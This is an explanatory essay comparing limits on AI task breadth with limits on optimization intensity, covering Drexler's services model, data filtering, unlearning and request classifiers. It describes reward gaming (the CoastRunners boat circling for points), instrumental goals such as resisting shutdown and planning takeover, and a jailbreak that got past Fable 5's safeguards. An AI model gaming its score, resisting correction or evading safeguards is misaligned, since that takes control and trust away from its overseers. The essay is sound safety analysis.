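# Limiting What an AI System Can Do or How Hard It Optimizes: Two Approaches to AI Safety Compared

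## What is the difference between limiting breadth and limiting optimization?

Limiting an AI system's *task breadth* narrows what it works on and what it may act on. For example, a bank might deploy an assistant that can answer questions about mortgages but cannot move money. Limiting *optimization intensity* restrains how hard the system, or the process that trained it, searches for results that score well. A developer can do this by stopping training early, or by having the system take the first acceptable plan instead of the best one it can find. Both kinds of limit are meant to keep a capable system from doing serious harm.

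For most of the history of AI, systems were narrow without anyone having to limit them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a clear shift since then towards general-purpose models, which can perform or adapt to a wide range of tasks. Building a narrow system now often takes deliberate work, so it is worth asking whether breadth is the right thing to restrict.

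### What breadth consists of

Task breadth covers the range of subjects a system is competent in, the actions it can take, and how far its assigned goals extend in time and space.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for the breadth of an AI system's competence. A system at level 1 masters a single task, such as one game, and cannot apply its skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, level 3 several domains that call on different mental abilities, and level 5 everything the human mind can do. They put the Go program AlphaGo at level 1, Waymo's self-driving car at level 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3.

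*Action scope* is the part of breadth that concerns what a system is able and permitted to do, given its tools, permissions, resources and running time. An AI financial adviser that executes trades may know the same things about markets as one that only recommends them, but it can lose millions of dollars before anybody checks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a similar quantity by combining how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, with surroundings ranging from a resettable simulation to the physical world. Waymo's car scores 4 out of 5 on this measure because mistakes in traffic are hard to undo. ChatGPT-3.5 covers more subjects but scores only 2, since it could affect the world only through the person reading its answers. Action scope depends on the deployment as well as the model, so it changes when somebody connects the same model to a browser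 or a payment account.

It is hard to determine how limited a goal is. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of these conditions. Filling one cauldron with water by one o'clock seems to meet them all, but the entry uses this example to show what can still go wrong. The example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the workshop.

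Suppose the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches 1, because the broom's camera or memory might be faulty, so another bucket always improves the odds by a tiny amount. The goal is limited to one place and has a deadline, but nothing limits how much effort the broom puts into it. A rule that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success would let the broom stop, but it wouldn't by itself forbid flooding the workshop to reach that 95%.

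### What optimization intensity consists of

Optimization intensity is how strongly a process selects for high scores on an objective, either during training or while the system is running. It also has several components, and limiting one does not necessarily limit the others.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to produce a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better, and the compute budget limits the model's size and the number of adjustments. Compute is a fairly indirect measure of optimization intensity because it doesn't reflect what the operations were for.

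*Selection pressure toward a score* is more specific. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-N sampling, in which developers draw N outputs from a model, score each with a second model, and keep the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, in many small steps, toward outputs that score well. Developers often subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it started. For both methods, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures the degree of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

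A system can also *search while running*, which uses inference compute, the operations a finished model performs. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) separates "direct" systems, which work out an answer on the spot, from "amortized" systems, which learn a mapping from situations to answers during training and then apply it. A classical chess program is direct because it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position and picks the best branch.

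Given more compute, a direct optimizer searches deeper, and its behavior can end up arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer instead approximates its training data more closely, so Millidge expects its behavior to stay closer to what people have already seen. Real systems mix the two. AlphaGo used a learned network to suggest promising moves and a tree search to examine them, and language models that write out long reasoning before answering also do some direct optimization at run time.

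### Counting selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a common unit in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system's objective favors them. Find the fraction q that rank at least as high as the outcome the system actually achieved. The number of *bits of selection* is then

log₂(1/q)

so each halving of the fraction adds one bit. Someone who generates 1,024 random candidates and keeps the best has picked out the top 1/1,024, and since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, that is 10 bits. The candidates might be chess moves or business plans. The arithmetic is identical, which means that one can state how hard a process selects without mentioning breadth at all. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match takes 19.9 bits.

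The figure of 10 bits is a simple count. Machine-learning papers usually report the KL divergence of best-of-n, for which the standard formula is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. For 1,024 candidates, this comes to about 8.6 bits after conversion. It is lower than 10 because the best of 1,024 random draws falls outside the top 1/1,024 of everything the generator could have produced about 37% of the time. Even this formula can overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case equivalent to a model with only two possible answers, each equally likely. The true divergence then never exceeds 1 bit, however many samples are drawn, because always choosing the better of two equally likely answers amounts to only 1 bit of selection.

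Bits have other weaknesses as a measure of optimization. They are always relative to a baseline, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes as a default distribution over outcomes, meaning what one would expect if the system did nothing or did something ordinary. Ten bits of selection over random strings of letters yields gibberish, while the same amount of selection over a good novelist's drafts might yield a very good chapter. Stuart Armstrong raised a separate objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), that bits measure how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. A plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan and only slightly better.

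Optimization is even harder to measure in systems that act in the world. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts a process that can try many explicit candidates with one that gets only a single path, such as a heat-seeking missile. The candidates in the first process can be counted, but the alternatives in the second are hypothetical, so the number of bits depends on which alternatives the analyst imagines. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can compute exact values for most real problems. A rule of "no more than 10 bits" would therefore be easy to apply to a best-of-N sampler but hard even to state for an agent that runs a company's servers.

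### Where systems fall, and where the dimensions blur

Crossing the two dimensions gives four rough types of system.

| | Low optimization intensity | High optimization intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Thermostat; robotic lawn mower | Chess engine; AlphaFold |
| **Broad** | Small chat model | Frontier agent |

The lawn mower runs without anyone steering it, but it has one job in one garden and hardly any search behind it. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, more accurately than the most capable scientists, and does nothing else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts a well-known grid that plots performance against generality. It puts AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish at the superhuman level for narrow systems, and it marks the same level for general systems as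 not yet achieved. (Performance is the result of optimization and not the same thing as intensity, though the two usually rise together.)

A good deal more systems belong in the bottom right corner now than when that grid appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that helped engineers with software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that public models' skills relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

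The table separates breadth and optimization more cleanly than real systems do. A small chat model may well have used as much training compute as AlphaFold, but it is in the left-hand column because that compute is spread across many subjects and the model does little searching when it runs. More compute can increase either dimension, and developers of general-purpose models usually increase both together, since more training on varied data tends to make a model better at each subject and competent in more of them. Longer running time also increases both, since letting an agent work for 30 hours instead of 30 minutes widens its action scope and gives it sixty times as long to search.

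Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) had the same problem in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* when they tried to measure capability, generality and control separately, and they concluded that the three are "not entirely orthogonal". Specializing in one domain may leave a system fewer computational resources for others. A system that gains more control over its environment can take new actions, which can make it more capable and extend the domains it can handle. Most relevant to safety, a capable, general system may find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it, and so widen the range of actions it can take. Other schemes, such as the division into autonomy, generality and intelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), have similar overlaps.

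### Proxies, Goodhart's law and instrumental goals

Three ideas explain why anyone would want to limit a system that is only doing what its designers asked.

A *proxy objective* is a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but understanding is hard to observe, so it measures exam results. Similarly, AI developers want a model to give helpful and honest answers, but no formula for that exists, so they commonly train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer and use its prediction as the score.

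*Goodhart's law* holds that a proxy that tracks the real goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when optimized hard. Under ordinary teaching, pupils who understand more do better in exams. If teachers' pay depends on the results, some will drill past papers and drop whatever the exam leaves out, so scores rise while understanding stays the same or falls. Only some ways of raising a score also advance the real goal, and stronger optimization is more likely to find the others. Leo Gao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimized against a proxy scoring model, tracked the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for the true objective, and found that too much optimization eventually hurt the true objective. As KL divergence from the starting model increased, both the improvement and the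 damage came more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization pressure under different methods.

*Instrumental goals* are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with many different final goals. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world might both start by saving money. In the Disney story, the apprentice tries to destroy the broom, which repairs itself and builds helpers that go on pouring. Nobody gave the broom a goal of survival, but it can't fill the cauldron if it is broken. Burden and Hernández-Orallo cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 hypothesis that highly capable and general systems may come to protect themselves and gather resources in advance, even when their assigned goals look harmless. Finding such a plan takes some knowledge of the world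 beyond the task and some search, so in principle limiting either breadth or optimization could make this harder.

### What a good limit must do

A good limit must first prevent serious harm, including harm from a badly chosen proxy or from a system that resists correction. It must also leave the system useful. Switching a model off is perfectly safe, but if a limit makes a model almost as useless as switching it off would, developers may remove the limit or users may switch to other systems.

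People other than the developer need to be able to check that a restriction is in place, since a regulator or a rival company has little reason to rely on a promise it cannot test. The restriction also has to last. A later user may retrain a narrow model on new subjects or connect it to new tools, and better algorithms can extract more capability from the same number of operations, so a restriction that is effective at release may be much less effective a year later.

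## Can a system be safe if its task is narrow but it optimizes very hard?

The best-known case that a narrow system can be safe even if it optimizes very hard comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler proposed that people could use a large collection of AI "services", each doing a particular job such as translating a text or designing a component, to get the same benefits as from a single agent that pursues its own goals across the whole world, which was a common picture of advanced AI. In Section 8, he argued that more powerful optimization can make systems with jobs of this kind safer, whereas many writers on AI risk assumed that it makes any system more dangerous.

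### How harder optimization could reduce risk

Drexler compares a competitive race car, which can't carry a load of passengers, with a bus, which will never set a land speed record. Engineers leave passenger seats out of the race car because the weight would slow it down, so no rule against carrying passengers is needed. An AI system's abilities likewise take up memory, training time and computation. If developers take that resource use into account, optimizing a translation system should remove any ability to plan a vehicle's path, and vice versa.

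Drexler makes a similar argument about what a system does. If a translation system's score depends only on the sentence it is translating, the system has no incentive to influence events in another country or next year. It also has no incentive to avoid influencing them, so he also wants the score to fall whenever the system uses up resources or causes unintended effects that people care about. A stronger optimizer will then do more to limit resource use and these effects. Penalizing computation also discourages bizarre plans, because searching for them takes computation that the task doesn't need.

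The claim holds only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalizes both resource consumption and off-task effects. Drexler considers these natural conditions for AI services, which have to deliver results on time and at a reasonable price. Developers can penalize computation by more than its market price to limit how much a system uses.

An invented example shows how much depends on the costs. Suppose a bakery has software that plans tomorrow's delivery round and scores each plan as follows:

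score = minutes saved − resource charge − side-effect charge

| Plan | Minutes saved | Resource charge | Side-effect charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the stops | 40 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| Rent a data center to check nearly every possible order | 43 | 12 | 0 | 31 |
| Send a navigation app false traffic reports to clear the roads | 60 | 3 | 50 | 7 |

A weak search might consider only reordering the stops. Without the penalties, a stronger search makes things worse, because it finds the false traffic reports, which save the most time. The penalties make reordering score highest, so a stronger search finds better orders instead. But if the developers forgot to penalize the trouble caused to other drivers, the false reports would score 57 and rank first again, even though the objective still covers only one delivery round on one morning.

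To catch omissions like this, Drexler suggests using models trained on large collections of human opinion to predict what people would approve of. Language models can now do this reasonably well, and would presumably predict that people would disapprove of the false traffic reports. However, predicted approval is a proxy objective, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. An approval model is therefore probably safer as a check on finished plans than as the score the system maximizes.

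### Short tasks and instrumental goals

Drexler also disputes that high intelligence has to produce instrumental goals. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it applies equally to small goals, such as translating one sentence.

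Bostrom's argument for instrumental goals assumes that a system's final goals concern the future. An agent that wants something in ten years' time has to survive until then, and extra money and computing power will probably help. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is working on, and more intelligence wouldn't extend that goal. Gathering resources or resisting shutdown would waste effort, so hard optimization should remove any tendency towards them, as Drexler argues.

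A system with a narrow task doesn't have to be ignorant. A really good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, and Drexler is happy for it to learn all of them, because its task is still only to turn one text into another. This qualifies the race-car argument. Optimization removes knowledge that the task doesn't need, but an ambitious task needs a lot of knowledge.

A narrow task can still lead to a plan that uses vast resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The board has only 64 squares, but "best possible" puts no limit on effort, so the deadline and the penalty for using resources have to limit it.

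The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who criticized Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), asked what a service would do if it could seize many more resources for its bounded task. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, who had summarized the report, answered that it would seize them, and that the hope is that the time limit leaves it no way to gather and use large resources. That is plausible for a translation due in one second, but less so for a task that runs for a day or more. A more capable system can also do more before any given deadline.

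One reader of Shah's summary asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, would eventually try to break out into the physical world for more computing power if its developers kept training it at Go. The reader thought it could become vastly superhuman without ever doing so. Shah explained that, in Drexler's view, a system becomes competent through practice. A first attempt at breaking out wouldn't help win the game, so training would discourage it long before the system got good at it. Another reader, Donald Hobson, objected that a system this dependent on trial and error wouldn't be very intelligent or useful, since people can often carry out an unfamiliar plan the first time they try.

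Shah had doubts of his own, because some systems learn or plan while they are running. He later said that an AI could make a plan to take over the world and study the relevant subjects until it was confident of success, rather than learning by trying and failing. The disagreement follows Millidge's distinction between amortized and direct optimization. Training can discourage habits that have already appeared, but a system that searches for plans while running may find one that never appeared in training.

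### When one general model does many narrow jobs

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single language model can translate, answer medical questions and write code, and companies use written instructions and some extra training to turn it into a mortgage assistant or a programming tool. Drexler has acknowledged that language models are very different from anything he anticipated, but he still thinks his picture of services fits because general capabilities can support focused roles.

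The race-car argument holds up less well, because it relied on unneeded abilities being expensive. A bank that pays for access to a general model gets its abilities in poetry and organic chemistry at no extra cost. Building a comparable model limited to mortgages would usually cost more, and so would removing the other subjects from an existing one. Optimizing for cost therefore tends to preserve off-task abilities. The pressure Drexler described to drop unneeded abilities still exists where running costs dominate, for instance in a speech recognizer on a phone or a small model that does the same job millions of times a day.

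Ngo had given a reason to expect this. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services also needed similar faculties, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. He also doubted that difficult work can be divided cleanly among separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

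Shah pointed to computer vision and language processing, where deep learning systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected collections of services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data grew.

In emails that Shah quoted with permission, Drexler replied that unified agents seem simpler only because the idea of an "agent" hides the machinery in an opaque box. He argued that whatever connects different skills inside the box should also be able to connect separate services. He expected few useful links between subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. That may be true of the subjects themselves, but developers found it convenient to train one model on text about both. Experience since then has mostly supported Ngo and Shah on this point.

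It is still debatable how much this damages Drexler's overall picture. In the discussion of Matthew Barnett's post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), one reader argued that the field had moved away from a modular economy of services towards three big laboratories with three big models, whose copies all shared the same memories and largely the same values. Barnett agreed that this counted against Drexler, but he considered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "just a bounded service" that didn't plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals.

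Both described GPT-4 fairly. It knew about a huge range of subjects, but a typical conversation gave it only a small task. A narrow service built on a model like this is safe because its tasks, tools and running time are limited, not because the model lacks dangerous abilities. Those limits are much easier to change than the model's abilities. Companies now give far more capable models long tasks and many tools without training a new model for the purpose.

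Extra training for a narrow job may also affect a model's behavior outside that job. Owain Evans's research found that fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) can make language models broadly misaligned even when the examples are narrow.

### Unbounded parts of a bounded task

Even if a system's overall goal is bounded, the processes that serve it may not be. Arbital's entry on tasks raises this problem for an enchanted broom that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Suppose the broom also has a memory-management routine that is designed to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". Because the routine has no stopping point, it could in principle keep rewriting the broom's software, or look for storage on other machines, long after the cauldron was full.

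Developers would therefore have to check every process in a system for open-ended aims. This is hard with neural networks, which Drexler expects may remain opaque. His conditions partly address this problem. If the score falls with every resource the parts use, a memory routine that consumes more than it saves lowers the whole system's score, and optimization should trim it. But optimization would not trim a subprocess whose excesses improve the result, such as Minsky's chess machinery, unless the penalty for the resources outweighs the gain.

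A service that writes plans raises a related problem. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, imagined asking one for a plan to cure cancer. The service is bounded, since it takes a request and returns a plan within a limited time. Dai asked why that would prevent the plan from involving human extinction or the deception of anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted that instrumental goals could reappear in the plan, but thought they would be easier to deal with there, partly because people can inspect a plan before anyone acts on it. Dai had already considered this, and pointed out that someone in a hurry could skip the inspection and pass the plans straight to machines.

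Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software, and would want people to break it down into narrower subtasks. If so, much of the safety depends on those people, who will be under pressure to hand that work over to software too. Ngo expected that combining many narrow services to handle new tasks would take an overseer with a broad understanding of the world, which might have to carry out and monitor plans over very long periods. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well, in which case their real disagreement was about whether such a system could compete. Ngo summed up his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

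### Narrow systems in dangerous fields

A system can also do great harm without straying from its task. A model limited to virology that designs viral proteins on request could meet all of Drexler's conditions, because each request is small, the answer takes minutes and little computation, and the model has no aims beyond the next answer. It would become more useful to someone planning to start a pandemic as it got better at its job. Limiting breadth doesn't help here, because the dangerous subject is the one the model is allowed to work on.

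Something similar happened with software for designing drugs. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a program their company used to design drug candidates. It rewarded molecules for predicted medical activity and penalized them for predicted toxicity. As an exercise, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the software rewarded toxicity too. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and turning a computer design into a weapon would take much more work. But the toxicity penalty was the kind of penalty for harmful effects that Drexler recommends, and anyone who controlled the objective could reverse it.

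Drexler accepts that bad actors could use strongly optimized AI for bad ends, and calls this a crucial concern. One precaution he suggests is to monitor which services a system uses. If a system that organizes food production requests help synthesizing neurotoxins, that might trigger a warning. This works best when the request is unusual for the setting, since a toxicology laboratory might routinely make the same one.

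The risk of misuse depends more on which subjects a system covers than on how many. A general model that can't provide useful help with making viruses more dangerous could well be safer than a specialist model that covers only that subject.

### The boat that wouldn't finish the race

The remaining problem is that a narrow system's score may be badly chosen. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard example. Most players of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as many points as possible.

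The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

This agent was about as narrow as a system can be. It could only steer a boat in one game, which would put it at level 1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The proxy failed anyway, because the agent was good at raising the score. A weaker learner might have followed the course and picked up targets on the way. The agent's narrowness only kept the failure from doing damage outside the game.

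Drexler's conditions might not have prevented this behavior. The objective was already limited to one game, and a penalty for collisions would have given the agent a reason to stop crashing. But the agent could still have circled the lagoon without crashing, because the score didn't reward finishing the race.

The harm from such a mistake depends on what the system can affect. A recommender system that maximizes viewing time also has a narrow objective, but it influences what millions of people watch. Drexler cites XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. Long conversations may mean that people find the chatbot helpful, or that they find it hard to stop talking to it.

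## Can a general model be made narrow, and does it stay narrow?

Many narrow AI products now run on general-purpose models that can do far more than the product needs. Developers can restrict a system at several stages, from choosing its training data to setting its permissions in use. Restricting the training data changes what the model learns, while later restrictions mostly leave that knowledge in place and limit what people can get from the model or what it can act on.

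| Method | Stage | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a specialist | Training | Everything outside the specialty | The specialty, including its dangerous uses |
| Filtering pretraining data | Training | Facts found mainly in the missing documents | General reasoning and the ability to use documents supplied later |
| Unlearning | After training | Easy access to certain knowledge | Much of the knowledge itself |
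| Domain classifiers | In use | Answers to requests in certain fields | All the model's abilities |
| Tool and permission limits | In use | Certain actions | All the model's abilities, and whatever harm text alone can do |

### Choosing what the model learns

The most thorough way to make a narrow model is to train a specialist from scratch. AlphaFold never learned to write English or find flaws in software, and anyone who wanted it to do either would practically have to train a new model. But this method suits few jobs that involve language. Even Drexler's translator needs broad knowledge to do its one job well. A specialist also has to compete with general models on price and performance.

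A developer can instead train a general model but leave out documents about a dangerous subject. A language model gets most of its factual knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. The model has little chance to learn facts that are missing from this collection.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models of the same design from scratch, some on the full collection of documents and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

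The full filter worked in two steps. A keyword search first cleared every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". This step cleared more than 90% of the collection and used very little computation. A small text classifier, which the researchers had trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, then checked the rest.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keyword search flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A milder version used the classifier in the final part and dropped 4.96% of documents there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

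The researchers used published multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology as a proxy for whether the models could help someone make a weapon, which they didn't test directly. Many of these questions could be guessed from their options. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which a model has to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

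The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On multiple choice, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

### What happens when someone retrains the model

Some developers publish a model's *weights* (its parameters), which lets anyone train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of text about the excluded subject. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it after 10,000 training steps. Other methods try to suppress knowledge after pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

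They accept that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain. The dataset they used contained 24,453 documents and came from a project that cost more than $200,000, which also produced the test questions. Really dangerous material might be much harder to put together. Filtering therefore makes retraining more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

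The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, similarly describes careful curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". The comparison is only with other safeguards, which are fairly easy to remove. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, handled only text, and were weaker than other models of their size. A frontier model can infer much more than they could, so the same filter might be less effective.

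Filtering also failed without any retraining when the researchers gave the models the relevant information. They had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, and they gave their own models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test because they could still read and reason. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so filtering is less effective when the model has wide access to documents. But anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, which may limit how much extra help it provides.

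Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behavior. Two other research groups had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, and some of their models became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. They present this as a hypothesis that would explain both sets of results.

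They also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones by training models on rewritten scientific papers full of errors. This did not convincingly improve on the protection from filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Suppressing knowledge the model already has

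*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is far cheaper than training a new one. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with a leading unlearning method, circuit breaking. This method adds small components to the model and trains them to keep the network's internal activity the same on harmless text, while making it unrelated to the original activity on harmful text. The aim is that the model can no longer use its harmful knowledge.

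In ordinary use, circuit breaking works about as well as filtering, and it did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden ones back. Anyone testing the model from outside will therefore find it hard to tell whether an ability is absent or only suppressed.

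The suppressed knowledge can even come back by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly became ineffective, while the filtered models got no better at the biology questions. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so a company could undo a restriction like circuit breaking without meaning to.

Circuit breaking prevented models from using dangerous passages on the open-book test, which filtering couldn't do. Models with both protections withstood several kinds of attack better than models with only one. None of the protected models withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

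### Blocking some requests: Fable and Mythos

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can control which requests the model answers without changing it. The usual tool is a *classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that checks for certain kinds of request and stops the main model from responding to them.

Anthropic uses classifiers to offer one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which differs only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in the same two fields (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic, in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, attributes gaps like this to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

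The arrangement began with Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In those sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's safety documentation for the two models, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks and far worse than Mythos 5. Fable 5 was therefore narrower than Mythos 5 only in being less capable in a few fields.

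Classifiers are easy to adjust. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards, which would be very hard to do by retraining. A developer can also tighten or loosen a classifier after release. For example, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 do some searching for software vulnerabilities while still blocking riskier requests.

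Deciding what to block is much harder, because helpful and harmful requests in biology can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including many harmless ones.

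In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask Fable about their lab results or a biology course. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable for much of their research.

Classifiers can also fail. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Within weeks, a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5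 and Mythos 5. Both models returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Anthropic could make that repair because it still controlled the model. Someone who got the weights could run Mythos without any classifier and use all of its abilities. Classifiers are therefore reasonable protection for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but close to useless for one whose weights are public.

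### Why a dangerous ability may have no separate part to remove

All these methods assume that a developer can separate a dangerous field from the rest of what a model knows. Critics object that abilities in one field often come from general ones. Finding a security flaw in a program, for instance, mostly takes reading code carefully, understanding how the program behaves, and patiently trying things. Programmers need the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A model could therefore still be able to work out how to hack after a developer removed every document about hacking from its training data. Removing its skill at reading code would make it useless for programming.

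Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, is good evidence for this objection. Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

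Similar evidence comes from biology, where Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy designers need such predictions because they use these viruses to carry treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained its models for the task, yet the Mythos-class models did better than models built specifically for proteins. The answers came from unpublished experiments, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

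Filtering can still help, and it should work better for biology than for hacking, where a model can often get what it needs from the code it is examining. Many facts in biology come from experiments, and a model that has never read the results can't work them out by reasoning alone. The Mythos-class models had presumably read a great deal of biology, and might have done much worse without it. But the virus test suggests that a strong model needs fewer specialist facts than a weak one, so a filter that is good enough today may have to remove more from the next model's training data.

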